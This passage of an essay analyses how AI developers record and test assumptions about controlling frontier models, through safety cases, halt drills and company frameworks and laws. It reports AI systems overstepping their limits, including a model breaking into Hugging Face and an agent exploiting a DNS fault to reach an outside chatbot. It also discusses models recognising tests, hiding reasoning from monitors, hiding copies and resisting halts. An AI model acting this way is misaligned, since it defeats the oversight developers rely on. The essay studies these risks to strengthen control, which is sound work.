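Some critics doubt that access can fix the underlying problem. In the pseudonymous newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and it is too close to the company. To support the last point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

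Gyges is right that METR can't compel an answer or stop a release. But it had no more authority in 2025, and Anthropic still corrected its answer about training pressure. Outside questions can help a company that wants to know where it is wrong. A company with something to hide could have repeated that the pressure was negligible, and METR would have had little evidence to dispute this except what employees were willing to say.

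### Asking staff separately

A company gives one answer to each item on a checklist even when its employees disagree, as they seemed to do a great deal in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees at several frontier companies felt that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

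The companies' replies did not settle whether the employees were right. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and people who talk to a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues, so the report can't establish what share of employees hold these views. But it shows that an evaluator who hears only the company's official answer could miss a serious dispute about whether that answer is true.

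In 2025, METR sought accounts from Anthropic employees but had interviewed only one person by the time it published. Anthropic had posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could also approach other employees privately. The one interviewee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers. METR also asked whether anyone had made a whistleblowing complaint about the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks, but employees may have had concerns they didn't report.

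One interview would probably miss even a fairly common concern. If one in ten employees knew that an answer was wrong, a randomly chosen interviewee would have a 10% chance of being one of them. With 20 interviews, the chance of reaching at least one would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Random selection would probably miss a problem that only three people in a company of thousands know about, so an evaluator should also choose people by their jobs. These would be the engineers who built the grading system for questions about training pressure, and the people on call at night for a claim about halting agents.

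The evaluator should choose the interviewees itself, because volunteers may be unusually loyal or unhappy. Anthropic's survey suggests that anyone who follows up with employees who gave worrying answers should also follow up with some who gave reassuring ones. Confidentiality is hard to guarantee on a team of three, and an engineer may reasonably fear that the company will guess who spoke. The evaluator could combine answers from several teams and publish only how many people disagreed with each of the company's statements.

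## Recording assumptions in a safety case

An evaluator who questions a company and interviews its staff collects many separate answers, and it can be hard to tell what follows if one of them is wrong. A safety case connects the answers in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The developer writes it, and someone else, such as a regulator, assesses it. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) count six UK industries that use safety cases.

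### The parts and their symbols

A safety case has a main claim, which its writers break into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. The context specifies which system the claims are about, where it runs and for how long. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but the writers don't support.

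Writers often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which engineers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Each part has its own shape. For the invented coding agent, which could do serious harm within 45 minutes of starting to misbehave, the diagram might include these parts:

| Part | Shape in GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rectangle | If the agent misbehaves, staff will stop it before it does serious harm. |
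| Argument | Parallelogram | Divide the 45 minutes between detecting, deciding and halting, and show that each stage keeps to its share. |
| Evidence | Circle | Records of how quickly the on-call team responded to past alerts |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | 400 engineers use the agent on the research cluster from February to July. |
| Assumption | Oval with the letter A | Every running copy is known and can be stopped within ten minutes. |

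The oval means that the writers deliberately take the statement as true without support. If they plan to support a claim later, they mark it with a small diamond instead.

This marking can expose a weak point, because a reviewer can find every oval in a few minutes and ask whether the main claim would still hold if that statement were false. In the example, a quick response to alerts would no longer help, because the team might halt only some of the copies.

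But an oval can also hide a weak point. Unlike a claim, an assumption looks complete without evidence, so writers who can't show that they know about every copy could make the diagram look tidier by moving that statement from a rectangle to an oval. The oval also doesn't show how much depends on a statement or how likely it is to be true, so "A chip without power computes nothing" would be drawn the same way as the statement about copies.

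Some assumptions are left out of a safety case entirely, and others are recorded as context, where reviewers are less likely to challenge them. "The agent runs on the research cluster" reads like a description of the setting, but the argument depends on the agent running nowhere else. Anthropic's staff could in good faith have recorded "The test machines have no internet access" as context.

A sensible rule would be to use a bare oval only for assumptions that aren't vulnerable. The ten-minute assumption is load-bearing and vulnerable, so the writers should turn it into a claim with evidence, or at least link the oval to a full record.

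The writers first have to decide what counts as the system. Long explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) that engineers draw a boundary, usually around the parts the designer controls. If they draw it too tightly, they never address some of the risks they are responsible for. For instance, a boundary around the research cluster would leave out machines a team had rented. Long doubts that the method transfers easily to advanced AI, because applying it there immediately raises unsolved scientific problems.

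### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or its evidence might not support it. Suppose the developer supports the ten-minute claim with a practice halt that stopped 50 copies in four minutes. A reviewer could object that another team may be running copies on rented machines, which would make the claim false. The reviewer could also object that the timing may be unreliable because it came from the agent's own log, or that even an accurate timing for 50 copies on a weekday afternoon is weak evidence about halting 900 copies on a Sunday night.

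The search for such doubts is central to Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2020. They want a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that people have searched for doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information is likely to change the conclusion.

Anyone working on the case can attach a defeater to a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument, and someone then has to investigate it. If the doubt is unfounded, the investigator adds an argument and evidence against it, which others may challenge. If the doubt is sound, the developer changes the system or the case. The developer can also accept a small remaining doubt, but has to explain why the risk is tolerable. Answered defeaters stay in the case so that later reviewers can see what people considered and judge whether the answers still hold.

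Under this approach, moving a weak claim into an oval does not protect it from scrutiny. But the search for defeaters stops when people run out of ideas or time, when defeaters may still remain. Writers could also pad a case with doubts that are easy to answer, so the number of defeaters they have dealt with is little evidence of safety.

Pre-mortems are a good source of harder defeaters. The on-call engineer who left an alert until Monday is a defeater for any claim that staff will act at night. Engineers used to ordinary machinery may not think of another, which is that an agent could hide a copy of itself. According to Long, safety cases usually concentrate on harm from a system's intended use and leave adversaries aside, but such an agent would be an adversary inside the system.

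### When the system keeps changing

A conventional safety case describes a system at one moment and is revised only at intervals, so it may miss changes between revisions, such as an increase in the number of copies of a coding agent. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic" safety cases in 2015, with an example from aviation. Engineers identify the uncertain parts of a case and collect data about them while the system runs. They then check whether the data still support the claims, and change the system or the case if they don't.

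When a signpost appears, a dynamic safety case shows staff which conclusions depend on the affected assumption. Suppose a routine halt takes eight minutes, one minute over the developer's warning level. The software that holds the case would mark as doubtful the claim that staff can halt the agent within ten minutes, along with the claim that they can stop it before it does serious harm. It would then notify whoever relied on that claim to approve overnight work. Without this link, the engineer who timed the halt might record a pass because eight minutes is under the ten-minute limit.

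The software can update only claims that someone has connected to a measurement. If engineers give the agent a new permission that nobody considered when writing the case, every indicator may stay green.

### How safety cases came to AI

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues set out how an AI developer could write a safety case, at a time when calls for evidence of safety seldom specified what the evidence should look like. Their method has six steps:

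1. Define the whole system, including its software and staff, and the setting in which it will run.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the files that make up a trained model) leaving the company's server.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as an agent together with the software that monitors it.
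5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause any of the outcomes alone.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause them in combination.

The third step is stricter than GSN's oval because developers must justify their assumptions. The examples are that the weights are secure from human attackers and that companies allowed to retrain the model will obey the terms of service, which are both assumptions about outsiders' behaviour. Clymer and colleagues count the developer's staff as part of the system, so a claim that engineers will halt an agent at night belongs in the later steps. A developer that looked for assumptions only at step three could miss the ones about itself.

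Clymer and colleagues also sort the arguments for safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that its systems are unable to cause a catastrophe, that its control measures would prevent one, that the systems can be trusted to behave, or that credible AI advisers vouch for them. They expected developers to move through these arguments in that order as systems became more powerful. The ten-minute claim belongs to a control argument, which assumes that some models will pursue the best strategy they have for causing a catastrophe. A team of testers has to look for that strategy and show that it fails, so practice halts of a cooperative agent would not be enough.

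Later in 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. Progress was slow, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still described the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The earlier timing makes sense after the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model.

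The documentation covers three kinds of safeguard, which 卜 summarises for the Chinese financial press in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The first applies to the training itself. Staff and automated tools should review the data, repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. The second is containment, for which OpenAI wants several layers of security, testers who continually try to break through them, and unalterable records of what agents did. The third is monitoring that catches nearly all misbehaviour of known types. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training run should pause automatically.

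The automatic pause means a tired engineer doesn't have to decide to stop an expensive run. But it depends on whether someone acknowledges the alert, and an engineer could acknowledge the alert without understanding it. Monitoring for known types of misbehaviour also relies on the assumption that the next serious problem will resemble an earlier one.

OpenAI's review rules are more unusual. A different staff member looks for flaws in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders in charge of a run are accountable in their performance reviews for the case and any incident. Staff should also be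 able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models.

Auditors should have enough access to check whether the safety case is valid. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, the company should activate a plan to pause all affected runs, which would tie the case's assumptions to a decision.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. It presented the guidelines as early and likely to change, and was reportedly still putting them into practice. They are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI thinks a developer should write down than of what it had written down by then.

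### One complete record

A leader with a veto needs something definite to examine. McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that a checkable answer about control needs a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. Here is an invented record for the coding agent's ten-minute assumption, as it might stand on January 25, a week before the trial begins.

| Field | Entry |
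|---|---|
| Exact claim | The launch service's list contains every running copy of the agent. Within ten minutes of an order to halt, every copy has stopped, and so has every program that a copy started. |
| Scope | Internal use from February to July, at any hour, with up to 1,000 copies, on the cluster or on rented machines. Excludes the time needed to notice misbehaviour and decide on a halt. Excludes stolen copies. |
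| Evidence | Four practice halts in January, one of them at night. The slowest took 6 minutes 40 seconds, and the largest involved 220 copies. On January 20, hardware records showed 214 copies running and the list showed 212. Staff ended the two missing copies, which were older than the launch service. |
| Owner | R. Hallam, head of cluster operations |
| Confidence | 80% that the next unannounced halt will succeed. No estimate for an agent that resists. |
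| Defeaters, open | A team could run copies on rented machines, and the rental company has not yet agreed to switch them off on request. Halts may slow down with more than 220 copies. The agent could hide a copy or block the command. |
| Defeaters, answered | Helper copies could outlast the copy that started them. On January 18 the cluster ended all 30 test jobs whose permits had lapsed. |
| Test | Every week, at an hour the on-call team does not know, security staff start harmless copies, some with helpers, and order a halt. The test passes if hardware records show nothing running ten minutes later. |
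| Expiry date | February 28, or earlier if anyone changes the model, the cluster or the agent's permissions |
| Action on failure | The head of research suspends overnight work the same day. Work resumes after staff have found the cause and two unannounced halts in a row have succeeded. If the head of research cannot be reached within 30 minutes, the security lead on duty suspends the work. |

An honest record may include facts that weaken the safety case. Here, the list was wrong the first time anyone compared it with the hardware, and the scope allows 1,000 copies although nobody has halted more than 220. A reviewer could reasonably limit the trial to 220 copies until a larger practice halt succeeds.

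The confidence is a forecast about a particular event, so people can later check whether Hallam's forecasts tend to be right. Four successes support only modest confidence. If halts worked half the time, four in a row would still succeed one time in 16. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of halts work, the developer would need 59 successes in a row, assuming the tests are independent and the system doesn't change. Weekly tests over six months would provide 26, enough to support a figure of about 89%. None of these figures would apply to an agent trying to avoid the halt.

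OpenAI now has some of the material for a real record of this kind. Its *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system of the same name that tracks the jobs running models on the company's research machines and can stop them. The system cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that when a job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses if someone has ordered a stop. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it. This addresses the defeater that the off switch might be broken when staff need it.

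The safety case still needs to state what the 35 seconds cover. They start when someone decides to stop, so they exclude the time spent noticing or understanding the problem. According to 凤凰网, the protection against failure covered all research jobs on frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research. Public services have separate arrangements. Two further defeaters follow from the mechanism. A file transfer that an agent has already started may not need any more output from the model, and a copy running on someone else's machines would never request permission from Control Room.

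### Bias and self-grading

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that evaluators may not notice. Hallam could fill the evidence field with successful halts and never think to compare the list with the hardware.

Clymer and colleagues' remedy is a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. The evaluator hears both sides, much as in a trial. The idea came out of the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod aircraft. Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators pay for it. OpenAI's dissent report is a less demanding version. It requires somebody to look for faults, but that person works for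 the company whose training run is at stake.

Dissenters also have to feel safe disagreeing. A week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had helped lead the company's safety cases programme. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They are one side of a dispute, and their letter can't establish how widespread the fear is. But if they are even partly right, dissent reports could become milder without anyone changing the rules.

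The people who grade a safety case may have the same interests as its writers. Under OpenAI's guidelines, only the company's own leaders have vetoes. Tying those leaders' performance reviews to the case gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but perhaps also to prefer a case that looks sound. Giving auditors access helps, provided they can act when they disagree.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that even independent auditors would be enough. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of doing great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would probably carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

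This objection is strong against treating a finished safety case as permission to proceed, but weaker against a single record. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning judgements into hard standards where possible, such as requiring an aircraft navigation system to locate itself to within ten nautical miles. A ten-minute limit for halting a model is a similar standard, and an auditor doesn't need a theory of how the model thinks to see that a copy is still running after 11 minutes. Passing the test is a much weaker reason to continue than failing it is to stop, because the test covers only one of the many ways in which control could fail. An auditor could make self-grading harder by choosing when the test happens and reading the hardware records directly, and a developer could agree to this without handing over its whole safety case.

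## What company frameworks, risk reports and laws put on record

A developer can keep detailed records about halting its models private. Outsiders mostly see safety frameworks and risk reports. In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of capability. In a risk report, it makes a case for how much risk its current models pose. Neither is written as a list of assumptions, so readers have to infer what each company relies on, much as Dewar's colleagues did with the Army's documents.

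Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached version 2 on April 15, 2025. No later version of any of the three appears to have come out by early December 2026.

In August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company's models were approaching or reaching thresholds in the existing document, which mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI was still applying that framework on September 1, when it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the framework had belonged to a preparedness team that OpenAI dissolved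 in July.

The three frameworks compare as follows on noticing misbehaviour and stopping a model:

| Company | Stated | Implied | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It will describe its monitoring in public and work towards logging all critical AI development. | Staff can carry out a pause once leaders decide on one. | Who may halt a running model, how, and how quickly |
| OpenAI | Certain dangerous abilities trigger stronger safeguards. | Tests will reveal a dangerous ability before a model uses it. | The alert and stopping times that OpenAI published elsewhere in 2026 |
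| Google DeepMind | It will look for critical levels of ability and plan mitigations in advance. | Tests will catch each level before it causes harm. | Halting a running model, at least in DeepMind's own summary |

### Anthropic's promise to report

Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. It now separates what it expects to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

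One of the policy's capability thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. Anthropic promises to describe these systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the remaining risk. It could keep that promise even if its monitoring were poor. Anthropic also expects, but doesn't promise, to have a strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

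For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. Anthropic would be unlikely to set this goal if it already logged everything. The commentary on its August report describes one gap, an employee whose AI use went unlogged. The plan also relies on the AI that reads the logs to report what it finds. Anthropic does warn in the policy that models this capable might have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety.

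The policy's provisions for pausing concern whether to develop or release a model. Anthropic commits to delaying in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. In one, it has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless rivals, the situation that prompted the rewrite. Since April the policy has explicitly allowed, but not required, Anthropic to pause in other circumstances.

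None of this covers an agent that misbehaves overnight. A decision to delay a release can take weeks, but the on-call team may have only minutes to act. The policy sets no time limit for a halt and names nobody who may order one.

Anthropic's risk reports could fill some of these gaps. The company must publish one every three to six months, describe its safeguards and how well they work, and later report any noteworthy departure from that description. This resembles an assumption record that has a claim and evidence but no test or action on failure. A more capable model can trigger an extra analysis between reports, within 30 days if the model is only used internally, but a safeguard failure does not. A containment assumption could therefore be false for months before a report mentions it.

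At least 200 employees see the full report. Until July, all staff with regular clearance saw it, but they now get a version with a few redactions. Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, demands one. The METR reviews of early 2026 therefore went beyond what the policy required.

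### OpenAI's numbers are outside its framework

OpenAI's framework tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" or "Critical" level in any of these areas needs stronger safeguards. Loss of control is not a tracked area, although the framework lists related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, as subjects for research.

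This design relies on the company knowing what its models can do, and in July 2026 OpenAI didn't. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities, The Next Web reports. The company had used its assumption about what the model could do to decide where it needed to test its assumption about how the model would behave.

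OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) changed the rule in August to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The rule still depends on a capability estimate, but the threshold is much lower than "Critical".

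OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts starts when its monitoring system surfaces the activity. The Next Web describes the target as 30 minutes from the activity itself, which would be a much stronger claim because it would include the time to detect. Under OpenAI's wording, if the detectors miss an agent for six hours and an alert goes out ten minutes after the system surfaces the activity, OpenAI has met its target.

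OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, comes closer to a list of assumptions because it explains which safeguards the company relies on at each stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. OpenAI says that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) cannot yet be trusted to prevent harm by itself.

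When staff begin to use a model for everyday work, OpenAI removes much of the model's isolation, giving it access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on alignment afterwards. Before removing the isolation, it tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. The decision therefore depends on the assumption that behaviour in these tests predicts behaviour on the job. That assumption may fail because models can often tell when they are being tested, though replaying real work should make the tests harder to recognise.

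The November document also describes how OpenAI would stop a model. A research job that reaches the internet should trigger an automatic halt, and staff can order one through Control Room. 日本時事新聞 explains that Control Room's 35-second delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and that OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. The halt happens in the shared system that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to build an off switch into their own programs.

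An incident on September 20 shows that meeting the timing condition depends on much more than those 35 seconds. An agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff overran August's 30-minute limit for pausing by about two hours. Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, would help only if the delay came from carrying out the halt.

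These times appear in company posts, which OpenAI can replace without revising its Preparedness Framework. The framework is older than all of the times and includes none of them. In September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its training practices, so some of the times may eventually move into a more durable document.

### Google DeepMind's expiring assumption

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm without additional safeguards. The summary on its *Frontier Safety* page lists protocols for detecting when models reach these levels, mitigation plans prepared in advance, and the involvement of outsiders "where required or appropriate". None of these concerns halting a model that is already running.

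An earlier version, version 2 from February 2025, stated an assumption along with the condition that would end it, which is rarer. DeepMind proposed to deal with deceptive models at first by automatically monitoring their written reasoning. It added that once models could reason effectively in ways a monitor can't follow, further safeguards might be needed, which were still being researched. A signpost would have made this condition more useful, for example a particular score on problems that a model must solve without writing anything down. AISI's results from December 2026 suggest that scores on such problems would be changing quickly.

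*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that version 3.1 of the framework merges misalignment with the automation of machine-learning research. This makes some sense, because a model that does much of a company's research has more chances to undermine it. The analysis describes the new version as an improvement overall but its governance section as thin, and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. It also reports that this was the only update DeepMind released without an announcement.

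### How Anthropic's argument changed as its models improved

In a risk report, a company has to defend the models it is already running, so the supporting assumptions are easier to find than in a framework, which describes what the company intends to do about future models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first such report, as practice for a future obligation. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that the risk met a standard set beforehand.

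Their argument began with three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable on complex tasks, it could not hide its reasoning while doing them, and it had no stable dangerous goals. They were moderately confident that the model lacked such goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think this was enough, so they also examined nine pathways to harm separately, including doing safety research badly on purpose, planting backdoors in code, and copying the model's own weights out of the company.

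The three claims protect against different things. A model with dangerous goals might still fail at a long plan, and a model capable of the plan might reveal it in its reasoning. But ordinary progress in AI is another shared cause that could undermine at least two of the claims at once, because a more capable model is more reliable on complex tasks and can do more without writing its reasoning down. The claim about goals then becomes harder to support too, since reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to learn what it is trying to do.

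In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, although it believed the model was below the threshold that required one. Anthropic (2026) explained that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so depended on more subjective judgements than the company would have liked. It published a broader risk report two weeks later and another in August.

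| Claim about Opus 4 in 2025 | Evidence in February 2026 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable on complex tasks. | A survey of 16 employees, which METR found inadequate | METR thought that models in use by July 15 might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. |
| It cannot hide its reasoning on such tasks. | An experiment on secret side tasks, in which Anthropic disclosed flaws | AISI found that recent models could solve much longer problems without written reasoning. |
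| It has no stable dangerous goals. | Artificial scenarios, which the model might have recognised as tests | Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test. |

The evidence has weakened most for the claim that the models are not capable enough, which used to be a large part of the case that the risk was low. The table doesn't show that the models had become dangerous, and METR still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low.

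Anthropic writes in its policy that the argument against sabotage "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to combine other kinds of support, such as restricting what models can reach, reviewing their code, monitoring them and showing that they are not inclined to deceive.

Most of these assumptions are about the company rather than the model. A gap in the logs mattered less in 2025 because Opus 4 probably couldn't have exploited it well. The same gap may be critical with a model that can. A future report would therefore need more detail on questions such as how fast reviewers can read code and which workloads the monitors miss.

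Bowman and colleagues say that the drafting and review of Anthropic's pilot report led them to revise their threat models substantially, and supported training changes intended to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor. The report came out on October 28 but described the risks as they had been in the summer. Such a delay would be more serious now that models change within months.

### The five assumptions DeepMind wrote down

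Of the three companies, DeepMind has published the most explicit list of planning assumptions, but in a research paper, not its framework. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out five assumptions on which its research plan rests. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means roughly a system that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks.

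| Assumption in April 2025 | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using broadly the current methods for the foreseeable future. | It still holds. OpenAI's new safeguards are built around reinforcement learning on large models. |
| AI ability will not stop at the human level. | The evidence is stronger. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which had defeated mathematicians. |
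| Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030. | An early date looks more likely, given METR's view of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. |
| AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed it up further. | Developers now plan for this, but it is hard to measure. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold twice between April and July. |
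| General ability will not jump suddenly relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort. | It is unsettled. OpenAI badly underestimated one model, but that could have been a failure of measurement. |

The last assumption, which the paper calls approximate continuity, matters most for control. If ability grows in step with its inputs, a developer can learn something about the next model by testing safeguards on the current one. If ability jumps, a monitor that worked on one model might be useless against another that arrives a month later.

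Continuity also gives limited reassurance, because the paper measures it against inputs rather than calendar time. Suppose that each doubling of research effort brings the same modest improvement. If AI does most of the research, effort could double every few weeks. Each step would still be small, but staff would have very little time to test their safeguards between steps. The timing condition can therefore fail even if the assumptions about continuity and acceleration are both true.

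Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to choose an indicator of acceleration. The company counts its threshold as crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, effective computing normally grows ninefold in a year, so twice the rate of progress would bring two years' growth in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July the company decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was contributing a great deal but overall progress was steady or slowing. Someone tracking only the overall rate could therefore miss a large contribution from AI if it was offset by a slowdown elsewhere.

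All five of DeepMind's assumptions are about how the technology will develop, which is the kind Iley and Bil found planners concentrating on. None concerns the company's own people or machines, yet the plan relies on both. Its second line of defence treats a model as a possible hostile insider and uses monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage it can do. The assumptions that somebody reads the alerts and that they can revoke the model's access in time would also belong on the list.

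### What the law requires developers to document

Legal duties have already led OpenAI to document one subject that was missing from its record. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on loss of control and on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. OpenAI (2026) said that the document explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

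California's act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how they set thresholds, apply safeguards and respond to incidents. It must also describe how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

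Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

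A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or injury. Without an injury, a model's behaviour can still be reportable if the model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a developer tried to halt a model and several copies kept running for an hour without hurting anyone, the developer might therefore never report it to the state. That near miss would be among the most useful things to report for testing assumptions about control.

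SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives their lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague, because it would be harder to show that a company had broken a promise of "appropriate monitoring" than a promise to halt any agent within ten minutes. The law requires a company to describe its approach but largely lets the company decide how precise the description is.

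The EU Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. The Code's safety chapter makes loss of control one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This covers both cases where the halt command fails and cases where the model resists.

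Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing such models. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model. Of these documents, this comes closest to requiring an assumption record, since the conditions are in effect a list of defeaters and could easily become signposts. The public gets at most a summary of the report, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

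The Code also requires tests, including model evaluations and, in many cases, evaluations by independent outside evaluators. These tests can show whether a model tends to deceive or resist, but they need not cover whether the developer's staff would understand an alert outside working hours or find every running copy of the model. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires an unannounced practice halt.

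An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers, before they began training a model, to build in the ability to shut it down completely. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

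## Turning a recorded assumption into a test

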